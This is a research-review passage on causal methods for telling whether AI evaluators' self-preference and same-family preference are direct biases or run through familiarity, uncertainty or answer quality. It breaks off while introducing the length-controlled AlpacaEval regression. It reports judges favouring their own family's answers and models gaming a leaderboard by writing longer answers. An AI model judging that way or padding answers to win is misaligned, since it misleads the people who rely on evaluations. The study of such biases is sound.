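# Direct and mediated causes of bias in AI evaluators

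## How AI evaluators work and why their biases are hard to attribute

An AI evaluator, usually called an LLM judge or judge, is a large language model that grades text. Given a question, one or more answers and some instructions, it returns a score or picks a winner. Developers and researchers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Judges make systematic errors, which tend to correlate with the judge's uncertainty, the difficulty of the material, and the group that the text or its author belongs to (such as the judge's own model family, a language community, or a famous university). When a judge scores one group higher than another, group membership may cause the gap directly or through another factor, or the gap may have a different cause. Telling these possibilities apart is a difficult problem of causal inference.

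### What a judge produces

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative judges from discriminative judges. Generative judges respond to a prompt in words and can give reasons. Developers fine-tune discriminative judges to turn a question and an answer directly into one number. Discriminative judges often serve as reward models, meaning that another model is trained to produce answers they score highly.

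Some judges score a single answer, for example from 1 to 10, or label it "correct" or "incorrect". Others compare two answers and choose A, B or a tie. These choices depend heavily on the order of the answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The usual precaution is to run each comparison twice, once in each order. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, then keep the winner if both runs agree or if one run is a tie, and record a tie if the runs produce different winners.

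A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so when a judge must print "A" or "B", researchers can often see how strongly it leans. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its basic measure, defining the judge's preference for A as the probability that it votes A, given the question and both answers. Judges at 0.51 and 0.98 both print "A", and only the probability shows that the first was nearly undecided.

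*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) lists current uses of AI evaluators, including reward modelling, benchmarking, test suites that decide whether a new version ships, and live monitors that flag policy violations in deployed products. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found judges from the GPT family in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of those used no other family. The review warns that a GPT judge may pass errors in GPT-written clinical text because both models have the same blind spot. In law, *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four frontier models to grade 23 models on magistrate-level legal writing. The four judges ranked the models almost identically, which suggests there was little noise in the rankings but does not rule out a bias that all four share.

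In a count of language-generation papers cited in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge validated it against human judgment. The paper's own test of ten recent models found 96.5% average accuracy at marking answers to hard questions right or wrong. This setting favoured the judges, since each had the verified answer in front of it and their own majority vote determined most of the labels used to score them. Equally accurate judges can still err in opposite directions. Even in this setting, switching models changed leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes that pass a wrong answer, by up to 56.1 percentage points.

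### Bias, and the quality nobody observes

Bias here means a systematic difference in a judge's verdicts that the quality of the texts does not justify. Zhou and colleagues formalize this by writing the verdict as a function f(Q, Z, C), where Q is the quality of the answers at the task, Z covers irrelevant attributes such as tone or length, and C is the context, such as the order of presentation. A judge is biased if changes in Z or C systematically change its verdict while Q stays fixed. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it cannot do the calculation has misjudged Q, which is an ordinary judgment error rather than a bias.

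Roytburg and colleagues define the bias of a judge that rates its own answers as its average preference for those answers minus the rate at which they really are better. Suppose a judge's answers are better 60% of the time, and it gives them an average vote probability of 0.9 when they are better and 0.4 when they are worse. Its overall preference is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, so its bias is 0.10. That figure is the 0.16 in credit the judge gave its own answers when they were worse, minus the 0.06 it withheld when they were better, so reporting only the net can hide much of both errors.

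The calculation requires knowing which answer is better. In mathematics or programming, one can check the result or run the code, which is why Chen and colleagues chose such tasks. Most judging involves tasks that have no such check, such as summaries, advice and conversation. Human labels are a weak substitute. Awuni and colleagues had graduate-level researchers label 400 pairs of answers, and the two annotators they retained agreed on 266 of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.482 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

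*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats true quality as a hidden variable, which it infers from the pattern of many judges' scores. It also infers other hidden factors that push several judges the same way, such as a shared preference for long answers. By default, it assumes that quality is the factor behind the strongest variation the judges share. This is sensible, but if that factor were a preference for length, the method would label length as quality. For such cases, *CARE* offers a fallback that uses a small set of human ratings, which brings back the problem of noisy labels.

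### A judge and its own family

The experiment by Awuni and colleagues illustrates most of the difficulties in attributing bias. A judge from each of four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four families. No judge saw its own output, so a "same-family" judge is a different-sized model from the family that produced the answer. On a scale where 1 is a win and 0.5 a tie, answers received average support of 0.551 from a same-family judge and 0.483 from the others.

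Same-family answers were also more familiar to the judge. Familiarity, also called likelihood or low perplexity, is how probable the judge finds a text word by word. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for same-family answers, a typical probability of about one half, and −1.38 for the rest, or about one quarter.

Hard questions can also make a judge look biased. Chen and colleagues found that models which solve a kind of task well also judge it well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across mathematics, factual knowledge and code. Roytburg and colleagues compare a judge facing a question it cannot answer to a student in a multiple-choice exam, who may guess or rely on shallow cues. A judge that guesses will sometimes choose its own answer, which looks like favouritism.

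Difficulty is a property of the question or text that exists before any judge sees it, while uncertainty is a state of a particular judge on a particular item, visible for example in vote probabilities close to one half. Some evidence suggests that the item matters regardless of who judges it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 medical items that one "decision model", a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, got wrong. Three LLM judges repeated its wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. Shared training could produce the same overlap, so this is suggestive at best. Difficulty can also differ between people and LLM judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) identifies summaries that people find easy to rate and LLM judges find hard, which a study that measures difficulty by human disagreement will miss.

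### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the suspected cause is group membership (whether the judge and the model it evaluates belong to the same family), and the outcome is the verdict. The diagram has a direct arrow from group to verdict, a path through familiarity, and a path through uncertainty, since a judge may be less uncertain about text it finds predictable. Quality also affects the verdict, as it should, and difficulty affects both the judge's uncertainty and its chance of being wrong.

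*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives standard definitions for the roles a third variable can play, and the family case has an example of each.

- A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. Familiarity is one if belonging to the judge's family makes a text more predictable and predictability raises its score.
- A confounder is a common cause of both. Difficulty is one if the same-family answers in a study happen to come from harder questions, where the judge also errs more.
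- A collider is a common effect of two variables. Uncertainty is one if familiar text lowers it and hard questions raise it.

An answer's family and its quality share a common cause, which is how the model that wrote it was trained. Quality could also be treated as a consequence of family. The choice matters little for the study of bias, because a judge should respond to differences in quality, and the analyst has to remove their effect either way. Difficulty confounds the comparison only when the groups answer different questions. Awuni and colleagues prevented this by having every family answer every prompt. Difficulty becomes a confounder again in any study restricted to a judge's own wrong answers, because those cluster on the questions the judge finds hard.

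A collider biases a comparison when the analyst holds it fixed. If an analyst compares only items on which the judge is equally unsure, the same-family answers in that set will tend to belong to harder questions, because their familiarity has offset the difficulty. Group and difficulty are then correlated within the comparison, even if they were unrelated before, and difficulty itself affects the verdict. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) discusses this class of mistake, in which adding a variable to a regression moves the estimate away from the effect the analyst wanted.

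Discarding data can have the same result. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, drop every comparison in which the verdict flips when the answers swap positions. This removes noise, but if a verdict's stability depends on both the author and the question, it also selects on a collider. Uncertainty can be both a mediator and a collider in the same diagram, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect of group and add a spurious association.

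### One correlation, three diagrams

Suppose a judge picks same-family answers 55% of the time and other answers 48% of the time, roughly the gap in the four-family experiment. Three different causes could produce the same table of wins and losses. The judge may respond to some mark of authorship, in which case the effect is entirely direct. It may respond only to predictable prose, whoever wrote it, and its family may happen to write prose it can predict. Or the judge may be accurate and its family may write better answers.

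The third possibility is a practical concern. Awuni and colleagues first computed bias the obvious way, by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, and the result correlated with the families' general strength at r = 0.95. On that measure Qwen, the strongest family, looked heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, looked almost neutral. They had to change the comparison to fix this.

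Measuring the third variable does not settle which diagram is right, because different causal structures can produce nearly the same data. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) presents four data sets with identical summary statistics and near-identical plots. Each contains an exposure, an outcome and a covariate. In every set, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of exposure, and exposure and covariate correlate at 0.7. Where the covariate is a collider, the true effect of exposure is 1 and adjusting for the covariate biases the estimate. Where it is a confounder, the true effect is 0.5 and the analyst must adjust. Where it is a mediator, the total effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0, so whether to adjust depends on which effect one wants to estimate. In the fourth set, the covariate shares one hidden cause with the exposure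 and another with the outcome; the true effect is again 1, and adjusting biases the estimate.

According to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), mediation and confounding are statistically identical. In both cases, the analyst measures how much the link between cause and outcome changes when a third variable is added. Suppose the same-family gap shrinks by half after an adjustment for familiarity. Half the effect may run through familiarity. But clear and correct answers may also be easier to predict, in which case familiarity is partly a proxy for quality and some of the shrinkage comes from removing a confounder.

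Choosing between the causal diagrams requires knowledge from outside the data. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes describe the set of causal models that fit the same data equally well, and show how added causal assumptions change its size. Some assumptions about AI judges are easy to justify. For example, a verdict cannot affect which family a model belongs to, because the family is fixed before any judge reads the model's answers. The assumption that familiarity is independent of quality is not guaranteed in this way, so it needs support from an experiment or an argument.

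### Why the remedy depends on the diagram

Hiding authorship reduces bias only if the judge reacts to authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated prose, because style can reveal who wrote a text. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of its real source. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Prose is harder to make anonymous. Mahbub and Feng found less self-preference when they replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, but more when they had the judge paraphrase the competing answer into the judge's style. Once the styles matched, they argue, the judge was choosing the answer whose content matched its own, which hiding authorship cannot prevent.

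If uncertainty causes the bias, a more capable judge, or one that reasons for longer before choosing, should reduce it, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that long written reasoning made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who compared such cases with equally wrong answers from other models, found limited evidence of any benefit. Greater capability also has mixed results. The strongest judge in Chen and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B, made fewer mistakes in mathematics than smaller models in its family, but when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

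Neither blinding the judge nor using a more accurate one would change the verdicts if the favoured answers are better. On the same mathematics problems, when exactly one answer in a pair was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. Deducting points from same-family answers to close the gap would then introduce a bias.

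## Definitions of direct and mediated effects, and the assumptions behind them

A researcher who claims that uncertainty mediates half of a judge's same-family preference needs to define mediation. The standard definitions use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened to the same item under different conditions. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) began the formal study of direct and mediated effects in epidemiology. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) added a formula for computing these effects from data.

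### Total, controlled and natural effects

Let G equal 1 when the judge and the author of an answer belong to the same family, and 0 when they do not. Let M be the mediator, in this case 1 when the judge is uncertain about the item and 0 when it is certain. Y is the support the judge gives the answer. M(g) is the uncertainty the item would produce with group membership set to g, and Y(g, m) is the support the answer would receive with group membership set to g and uncertainty set to m. With E for the average over items, the effects are:

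- Total effect: E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. Group membership changes, and uncertainty changes with it.
- Controlled direct effect at m: E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]. Group membership changes while every item has the same uncertainty m, so there is one such effect for each value of m.
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. Group membership changes while each item keeps the uncertainty it would have had with an other-family author.
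- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. The author stays other-family, but each item takes the uncertainty it would have had with a same-family author.

Pearl's example is sex discrimination in hiring, with men as the reference group and qualifications as the mediator. The natural direct effect is how much men's hiring would change if employers treated men's applications as they treat women's. The natural indirect effect is how much men's hiring would change if men had the same qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men.

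Robins and Greenland had called the natural direct effect the "pure" direct effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition, renamed it, and added stronger independence assumptions that let him compute it from data. Those assumptions are needed because Y(1, M(0)) mixes two conditions. An answer with a same-family author shows its support under G = 1, but not how uncertain the judge would have been under G = 0. Pearl's mediation formula fills the gap with group averages:

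E[Y(g, M(g′))] = Σₘ E[Y | G = g, M = m] × P(M = m | G = g′)

The analyst takes the average support that group g receives at each level of uncertainty, then averages these values, weighting each level by how often it occurs in group g′. With g = 1 and g′ = 0, subtracting the other-family average from the result gives the natural direct effect, which is therefore a weighted average of the controlled direct effects. To adjust for confounders, the analyst applies the formula within each level of the confounders and averages the results.

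### A worked example

Suppose a study finds the following averages, and that nothing confounds them.

| Author | Chance the judge is uncertain | Support when certain | Support when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other family | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Same family | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Other-family answers receive 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.45 on average, and same-family answers receive 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56, so the total effect is 0.56 − 0.45 = 0.11.

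We can split the total effect of 0.11 in two equally valid ways. If we first change the author and leave uncertainty at its other-family level, support becomes 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. The direct effect is then 0.05, and the remaining 0.06 runs through uncertainty. If we change uncertainty first, other-family answers with same-family uncertainty receive support of 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48. The indirect effect is then 0.03, and changing the author adds the other 0.08. The mediated share is 55% in the first calculation and 27% in the second.

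The results differ because group membership and uncertainty interact. A same-family author raises support by 0.10 when the judge is certain and by nothing when it is uncertain. The share of items on which the judge is certain is also about 30 percentage points higher when its own family wrote the answer. The product of these two differences, 0.03, is the interaction. It arises only when both authorship and certainty change, and whether it counts as direct or indirect is a matter of convention. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) gives the general rule that the total effect equals the indirect effect under one group condition plus the direct effect under the other. Pearl's two natural effects both start from the other-family condition, so here they are 0.05 and 0.03, and their sum is smaller than the total effect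 by the size of the interaction.

The controlled direct effect is 0.10 if the judge is certain about every item and 0 if it is uncertain about every item. These numbers may be more useful to a developer. In this example, making the judge always certain would shrink the gap only from 0.11 to 0.10, though someone who reads that 55% of the bias runs through uncertainty will probably expect it to shrink by about half. Robins and Greenland point out that one can estimate the fraction of an effect that controlling the intermediate would prevent, even where the direct and indirect effects cannot be separated. No developer would want to make every item uncertain, but doing so would prevent 100% of the effect here, while removing all uncertainty would prevent 9%.

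Traditional mediation analysis estimates the indirect effect by fitting linear regressions and multiplying the effect of group on mediator by the effect of mediator on outcome. Imai and colleagues show that this assumes the indirect effect is the same in both groups. With equal numbers of answers from each group, a regression of support on group and uncertainty without an interaction term would estimate the direct effect in the example as 0.068. If same-family answers made up only a quarter of the data, as they do for each judge in a balanced panel of four families, the same regression would give 0.075, even though the judge's behaviour was unchanged. Adding the interaction term recovers all the figures given earlier in the section.

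A leaderboard operator might instead want to compare the current set of answers with one that has no same-family answers. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) reviews such "population intervention" effects. Items already in the reference group contribute nothing to these effects. When a quarter of the answers come from the judge's family, the average support on the leaderboard is about 0.03 higher than it would be without the same-family effect.

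### Four conditions and what they mean for judges

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gives four conditions under which we can identify the natural effects from data. Each corresponds to a claim about AI judges that could be true or false.

1. *No unmeasured common cause of group and verdict.* Same-family and other-family answers must respond to equally hard questions, and the analyst must have accounted for any difference in their quality. Having every family answer every prompt, as Awuni and colleagues did, meets the first requirement. The second is harder.
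2. *No unmeasured common cause of uncertainty and verdict.* Difficulty is an obvious candidate. Another is how close the two answers are in quality. A near tie makes the judge uncertain and pulls its support towards one half, whoever wrote the answers.
3. *No unmeasured common cause of group and uncertainty.* Same-family answers must not be concentrated on topics that the judge finds easy. The same design takes care of this.
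4. *No common cause of uncertainty and verdict that group membership itself affects.* Familiarity almost certainly violates this, since family affects it and it may affect both uncertainty and the verdict. Quality is a second violation if one regards it as a consequence of family.

Randomly assigning authors to items would satisfy the first and third conditions but would not guarantee the second and fourth. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment with the same weakness, in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One newscast presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the newscast changed the students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they valued public order. They assigned the newscasts at random but could not randomize the students' concern for order, and political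 ideology could affect both that concern and tolerance. Similarly, randomizing author labels would not randomize the judge's uncertainty, which is still its own response to the item.

Significance tests on measured variables cannot detect a common cause that nobody measured. Yet *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Black and white residents of Louisiana's industrial corridor, treats the first three of VanderWeele's conditions as satisfied after checks for significant associations among exposure, mediator and outcome. The study does acknowledge that the fourth condition is hard to meet for race, because long-standing racialization may bring in other factors.

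Omitting a common cause may cause only a small error. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive formulas for the size of collider bias. For a judge, the collider is uncertainty. Suppose that half the questions are hard and that the judge is uncertain about 30% of easy and 70% of hard other-family answers, and about 10% of easy and 30% of hard same-family answers. These rates average to 0.5 and 0.2, as in the worked example. Among the items the judge is certain about, hard questions account for 30% of the other-family answers and 44% of the same-family answers. If a hard question changed support by 0.20, ignoring difficulty would cause an error of just under 0.03 in the controlled direct effect of 0.10.

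### The cross-world condition

The fourth condition stands in for a more abstract requirement:

Y(g, m) is independent of M(g′), for every m and for g ≠ g′

One assumption is that knowing how uncertain the judge would have been if another model family had written the answer would not help predict how much support the same-family answer would get at a given level of uncertainty. Statisticians call this assumption "cross-world" because it relates quantities under two conditions that cannot both hold for an item at once.

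Researchers often treat the cross-world assumption as equivalent to the fourth condition. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that this presupposes a model in which the unmeasured influences on each variable are independent of one another. They describe a hypothetical study of knee replacement, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. In people who have not had the operation, a gene slows walking but does not affect quality of life in any other way. In people who have had it, the gene has no effect on the artificial knee but causes scarring, which lowers quality of life without changing walking speed. Neither group shows any ordinary confounding, but the cross-world assumption is false because the same gene affects walking speed without surgery and quality of life with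 it.

A hypothetical case of the same kind changes the worked example a great deal. Suppose half of all prompts call for a table. The judge is uncertain about other families' answers when they contain a table and certain when they don't. For its own family's answers, the judge's uncertainty is unrelated to tables, but the family ends each table with a summary line that sways the judge when it is uncertain. Support for uncertain same-family answers is then 0.60 with the line and 0.20 without it, which average to the 0.40 in the results table, and every other number in the results table also stays the same.

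But the judge would have been uncertain about another family's answer on exactly those items where its own family adds the line. If its uncertainty on each item were held at what it would have been for another family's answer, same-family answers would receive 0.60, whereas the mediation formula gives 0.50. The true natural direct effect is therefore 0.15, and the remainder, which runs through uncertainty, is −0.04. An analyst who knew which prompts called for tables could correct the error by applying the formula separately to each kind of prompt. Without that knowledge, the analyst would report a direct effect of 0.05 and an indirect effect of 0.06, which has the wrong sign.

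A randomized experiment on group and uncertainty would not expose the mistake, because it would reproduce the same averages. Robins and Richardson (2010) make this point in general in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. Some philosophers of causation conclude that such claims are unscientific because no experiment can refute them. Robins and Richardson do not go that far, because many experiments possible in principle are infeasible or unethical, and even feasible ones rest on untestable assumptions. Naimi et al. (2014) review this and other objections to natural effects for epidemiologists. Without the cross-world assumption, and with support read as a rate of winning, the worked example only places the natural direct effect between −0.35 and 0.45.

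Andrews and Didelez note that checking the assumption would take a crossover trial without carryover, in which the same individual goes through both conditions and the first does not affect the second. Such trials are rarely possible in medicine but easy to run on an AI judge, because a model with fixed weights and a cleared context retains nothing from one run to the next. A researcher can present one answer under two different author labels and record the judge's uncertainty each time, which gives both M(0) and M(1) for the same item. To observe Y(1, M(0)), the researcher must also run the judge under one label with its uncertainty set to the value recorded under the other. Experiments that set the mediator attempt this.

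### When group membership causes a confounder

Familiarity (L) is a problem even for an analyst who has measured it. To find Y(1, M(0)), the analyst must use the same-family value, L(1), where familiarity directly affects the verdict, and the other-family value, L(0), where it affects the judge's uncertainty. This requires knowing how the two values are related for a single item, but each answer reveals only one of them. Andrews and Didelez show that the cross-world condition fails because the unmeasured influences on L are the same in both conditions, which makes L(0) and L(1) correlated. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) credits Avin, Shpitser and Pearl with proving that such a variable, which they call a "recanting witness", generally rules out identification of natural effects.

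A panel in which every family answers every prompt partly solves this problem. If the prompt is the unit of analysis, the data include both familiarity values and the judge's uncertainty about each answer. The analyst must still assume that no other common cause has been left out.

Leaving familiarity out of the analysis does not help. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, examines linear models in which a cause acts through one intermediate variable that affects the outcome both directly and through a second. For a judge, family would change familiarity, and familiarity would change both uncertainty and the verdict. A regression that controls for uncertainty but not familiarity then underestimates the size of the family effect that bypasses uncertainty, because at any given level of uncertainty the same-family answers tend to be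 unusually unpredictable for their family.

Controlled direct effects survive the problem, as long as the analyst measures familiarity and handles it correctly. Robins and Greenland recommend a method called G-computation, which for this case is:

E[Y(g, m)] = Σₗ E[Y | G = g, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | G = g)

The analyst finds the support for group g at each level of familiarity, with uncertainty at m, and averages over group g's actual distribution of familiarity. This keeps familiarity's direct influence on the verdict in the effect of family, whereas an ordinary regression that held familiarity fixed would remove it. The analyst can also recover natural effects if the effect of group membership on the verdict is the same at every level of the mediator, an assumption that Imai and colleagues attribute to Robins. The worked example violates this assumption, since the effect is 0 for uncertain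 items and 0.10 for certain ones.

### Interventional effects

When group membership causes a confounder, researchers usually estimate interventional effects instead. These are defined by assigning each item a level of uncertainty drawn at random from one group's distribution, rather than the level that item would have had. The interventional direct effect compares same-family and other-family authors when both get random draws from the other-family distribution. The interventional indirect effect keeps the author fixed and compares draws from the two distributions. Neither effect uses a cross-world quantity, and both can be computed when familiarity is measured.

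*The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization* takes this approach to racial disparities in dementia, with a blood marker of inflammation as the mediator. One variant of the *APOE* gene is associated with both that marker and dementia, and is more common among the study's Black participants of African ancestry. This put the natural effects in doubt, so the study used interventional effects to test whether its findings held up.

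When no such confounder exists, interventional effects equal natural ones, so the worked example would again give 0.05 and 0.06. The objection is that in other cases they may not measure mediation. Suppose half the questions are factual and half are open-ended. On factual questions, the judge is uncertain about every other-family answer and certain about every same-family one, but uncertainty doesn't affect its verdict. On open-ended questions, uncertainty would lower support by 0.20, but the judge is always certain. Group membership has no direct effect either. Changing an answer's author would therefore change no verdict, so the total effect is zero.

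A random draw from the other-family distribution, however, makes half of the open-ended items uncertain. This lowers average support by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05, which becomes the interventional indirect effect. The indirect effect is therefore nonzero even though no item has any mediation, and the direct and indirect effects add up to 0.05 when the true total effect is 0. Drawing separately within factual and open-ended questions fixes this example, but it doesn't help when the variable that separates the two kinds of item is itself a consequence of group membership, which is the situation interventional effects were supposed to handle. Interventional effects still correctly describe what would happen under a policy of reassigning uncertainty at random.

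### Whether group membership can be a cause

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to set G to 0 or 1. The statistician Paul Holland's slogan, "no causation without manipulation", would rule out as causes any traits that nobody can assign. Pearl accepts causes that no human could manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides, as long as a well-specified model implies what would follow from changing them. Suk and Lyu (2026) review this dispute in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* as it applies to exam questions that disadvantage some groups of students. They side with Holland on practical grounds, since a test developer wants to know what to change.

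The stated author of a text is easy to vary in an experiment. A researcher can change the name or model given in the prompt, keep everything else the same, and assign the labels at random. Greiner and Rubin similarly propose studying perceived race instead of race itself, for example by changing the names on job applications. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that some researchers accept randomized racial labels on fictitious patients as a well-defined intervention. Critics reply that a perceived label does not capture everything race involves. Similarly, an experiment on author labels measures how an AI judge responds to the label, and would miss a penalty for the way non-native writers phrase their sentences.

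Model family is less straightforward. A researcher can have Qwen answer a prompt instead of Llama, which is a definite intervention on the prompt, but the answer's length, wording and correctness all change together. For a fixed text, "the same answer from a different family" can only mean that the label is different or that two families happened to produce the same text. Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", which also describes model family fairly well. Unlike race, though, same-family status is a relation between an author and a judge, so a researcher can also change it by keeping the text and replacing the judge. This holds the wording constant but changes the judge's ability and leniency.

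Direct and mediated effects are hardest to define when the cause is a person's demographic group. Asking how a judge would have scored an essay if its author had grown up speaking another language means imagining a different life, and probably a different essay. Background variables are also hard to classify as confounders or mediators. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* observes that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, while socioeconomic position in adulthood may mediate it. The race coefficient after adjusting for socioeconomic position is an unconfounded effect in the first case and a direct effect in the second.

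VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) offer a way around the problem. According to Suk and Lyu's summary, they would ask about interventions on things that can change, such as education or income, rather than on race itself. The worked example can be read this way if essays by native speakers replace same-family answers and essays by non-native speakers replace the other answers. If the judge were uncertain about non-native speakers' essays only as often as it is about native speakers' essays, average support for the non-native speakers' essays would rise from 0.45 to 0.48, and the gap would fall from 0.11 to 0.08. The calculation is the same as for the natural indirect effect, but it doesn't require imagining a change in a person's first language. The claim also needs less support, because it requires only that nothing unmeasured affects both uncertainty and verdict within each group.

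*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* defines effects without interventions. The analyst works out which background conditions would have been different if the exposure had been different, then traces their consequences. If the exposure is the model family, the training data would change along with the name. The result depends on which alternative backgrounds the analyst considers likely, and it is not obvious how to choose them for a language model, let alone for a person.

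### Splitting group membership into components

Robins and Richardson suggested another way to connect mediation with possible experiments, which is to split the cause into components that act by different routes. A cigarette, for example, contains nicotine and other substances, and someone could manufacture a cigarette with one and not the other. If one component affects heart attacks only through blood pressure and the other only by different routes, then the indirect effect is the effect of changing the first component, and the direct effect is the effect of changing the second. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops this idea into a general theory.

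For a judge, G would split into G_M, which affects only uncertainty, and G_Y, which affects the verdict by every other route. In ordinary data the two always have the same value. The separable direct effect is the change in support when G_Y goes from 0 to 1 while G_M stays fixed, and the separable indirect effect is the change when G_M goes from 0 to 1 while G_Y stays fixed. These definitions don't require anyone to set the judge's uncertainty or combine two incompatible conditions for one item. Robins and colleagues show that when ordinary data identify these effects, the mediation formula still gives their values. The figure of 0.05 in the worked example then becomes a prediction that an experiment could disprove. If researchers gave other-family answers the G_Y component alone, average support should rise from 0.45 to 0.50.

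The components are hard to find. A phrase in which a model names itself might serve as G_Y, and predictable wording as G_M. But predictable wording may also directly lead the judge to favor a text, and a model's name may make the judge more certain. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) calls the requirement that each component keep to its own route the "dismissible components condition". The condition may fail if the treatment causes a confounder or if the mediator and outcome have unmeasured common causes, so familiarity is a problem for this approach as well. When the condition fails, separable effects are still well defined, provided someone could really change each component. But according to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025), they can no longer be interpreted as mediation.

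Suk and Lyu apply the idea to people. Only students who knew that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three could solve one question on a New York algebra exam, which put students still learning English at a disadvantage unrelated to their algebra. Suk and Lyu divide language-learner status into knowledge of English vocabulary and comprehension of teaching in English. Vocabulary affects the answer to this question directly, while comprehension of teaching affects how much mathematics the student has learned. A school can address either one, and the exam writers can reword the question. A study of essay scoring could similarly divide non-native authorship into features of the prose that should affect the score and features that should not.

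The components need not be physical parts of the original cause. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) notes that the split can be valid even for a treatment that cannot be taken apart. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) adds that substitutes for the real components explain how the original treatment works only under further assumptions. A sentence such as "you wrote this answer" is a substitute of this kind, because it is not part of the texts judges normally see. An experiment that inserts it explains ordinary same-family preference only if the sentence influences the judge in the same way as the cues already in a model's prose.

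Some same-family answers also lack those natural cues, and some other-family answers have them. A statistician's blog post, *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis*, shows that the effect of the cue itself equals the usual natural direct effect divided by the difference in how often the cue appears in the two groups. If it appears in 80% of same-family answers and 30% of the others, the 0.05 in the worked example implies that the cue raises support by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. The usual estimate is therefore a lower bound on the size of the cue's effect. This result holds only if the cue is unrelated to the judge's uncertainty within each family, and if family affects the verdict only through the cue and that uncertainty.

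## Regression studies that adjust for length and answer quality

Regression is the easiest way to look for a direct effect, because it needs only verdicts that judges have already given. The analyst adds a third variable to an equation that predicts the verdict from the answer's author, and treats the author's remaining effect as direct. Studies of AI judges have mostly adjusted for length, which is easy to count, and for answer quality, which someone has to measure first.

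### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard for chat models. Each model answers the same 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares every answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to its answer being better. The designers randomized the order of the answers but did not control for length, because human raters in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once AlpacaEval was in use, it became clear that developers could raise their models' win rates substantially by making them wordier.

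In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They assume that the choice of model affects the verdict directly, through quality, and indirectly, through spurious features such as length. They present their corrected win rate as an estimate of the direct effect, and cite methods for controlled direct effects as their inspiration. Because they name the causal effect they want to estimate, readers can check whether the corrected win rate measures it.

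Their equation for the probability that the judge prefers model m's answer to instruction x is as follows (the baseline never changes, so its own parameters drop out):

P = logistic[θₘ + φₘ × tanh(Δ / s) + ψₘ × γₓ]

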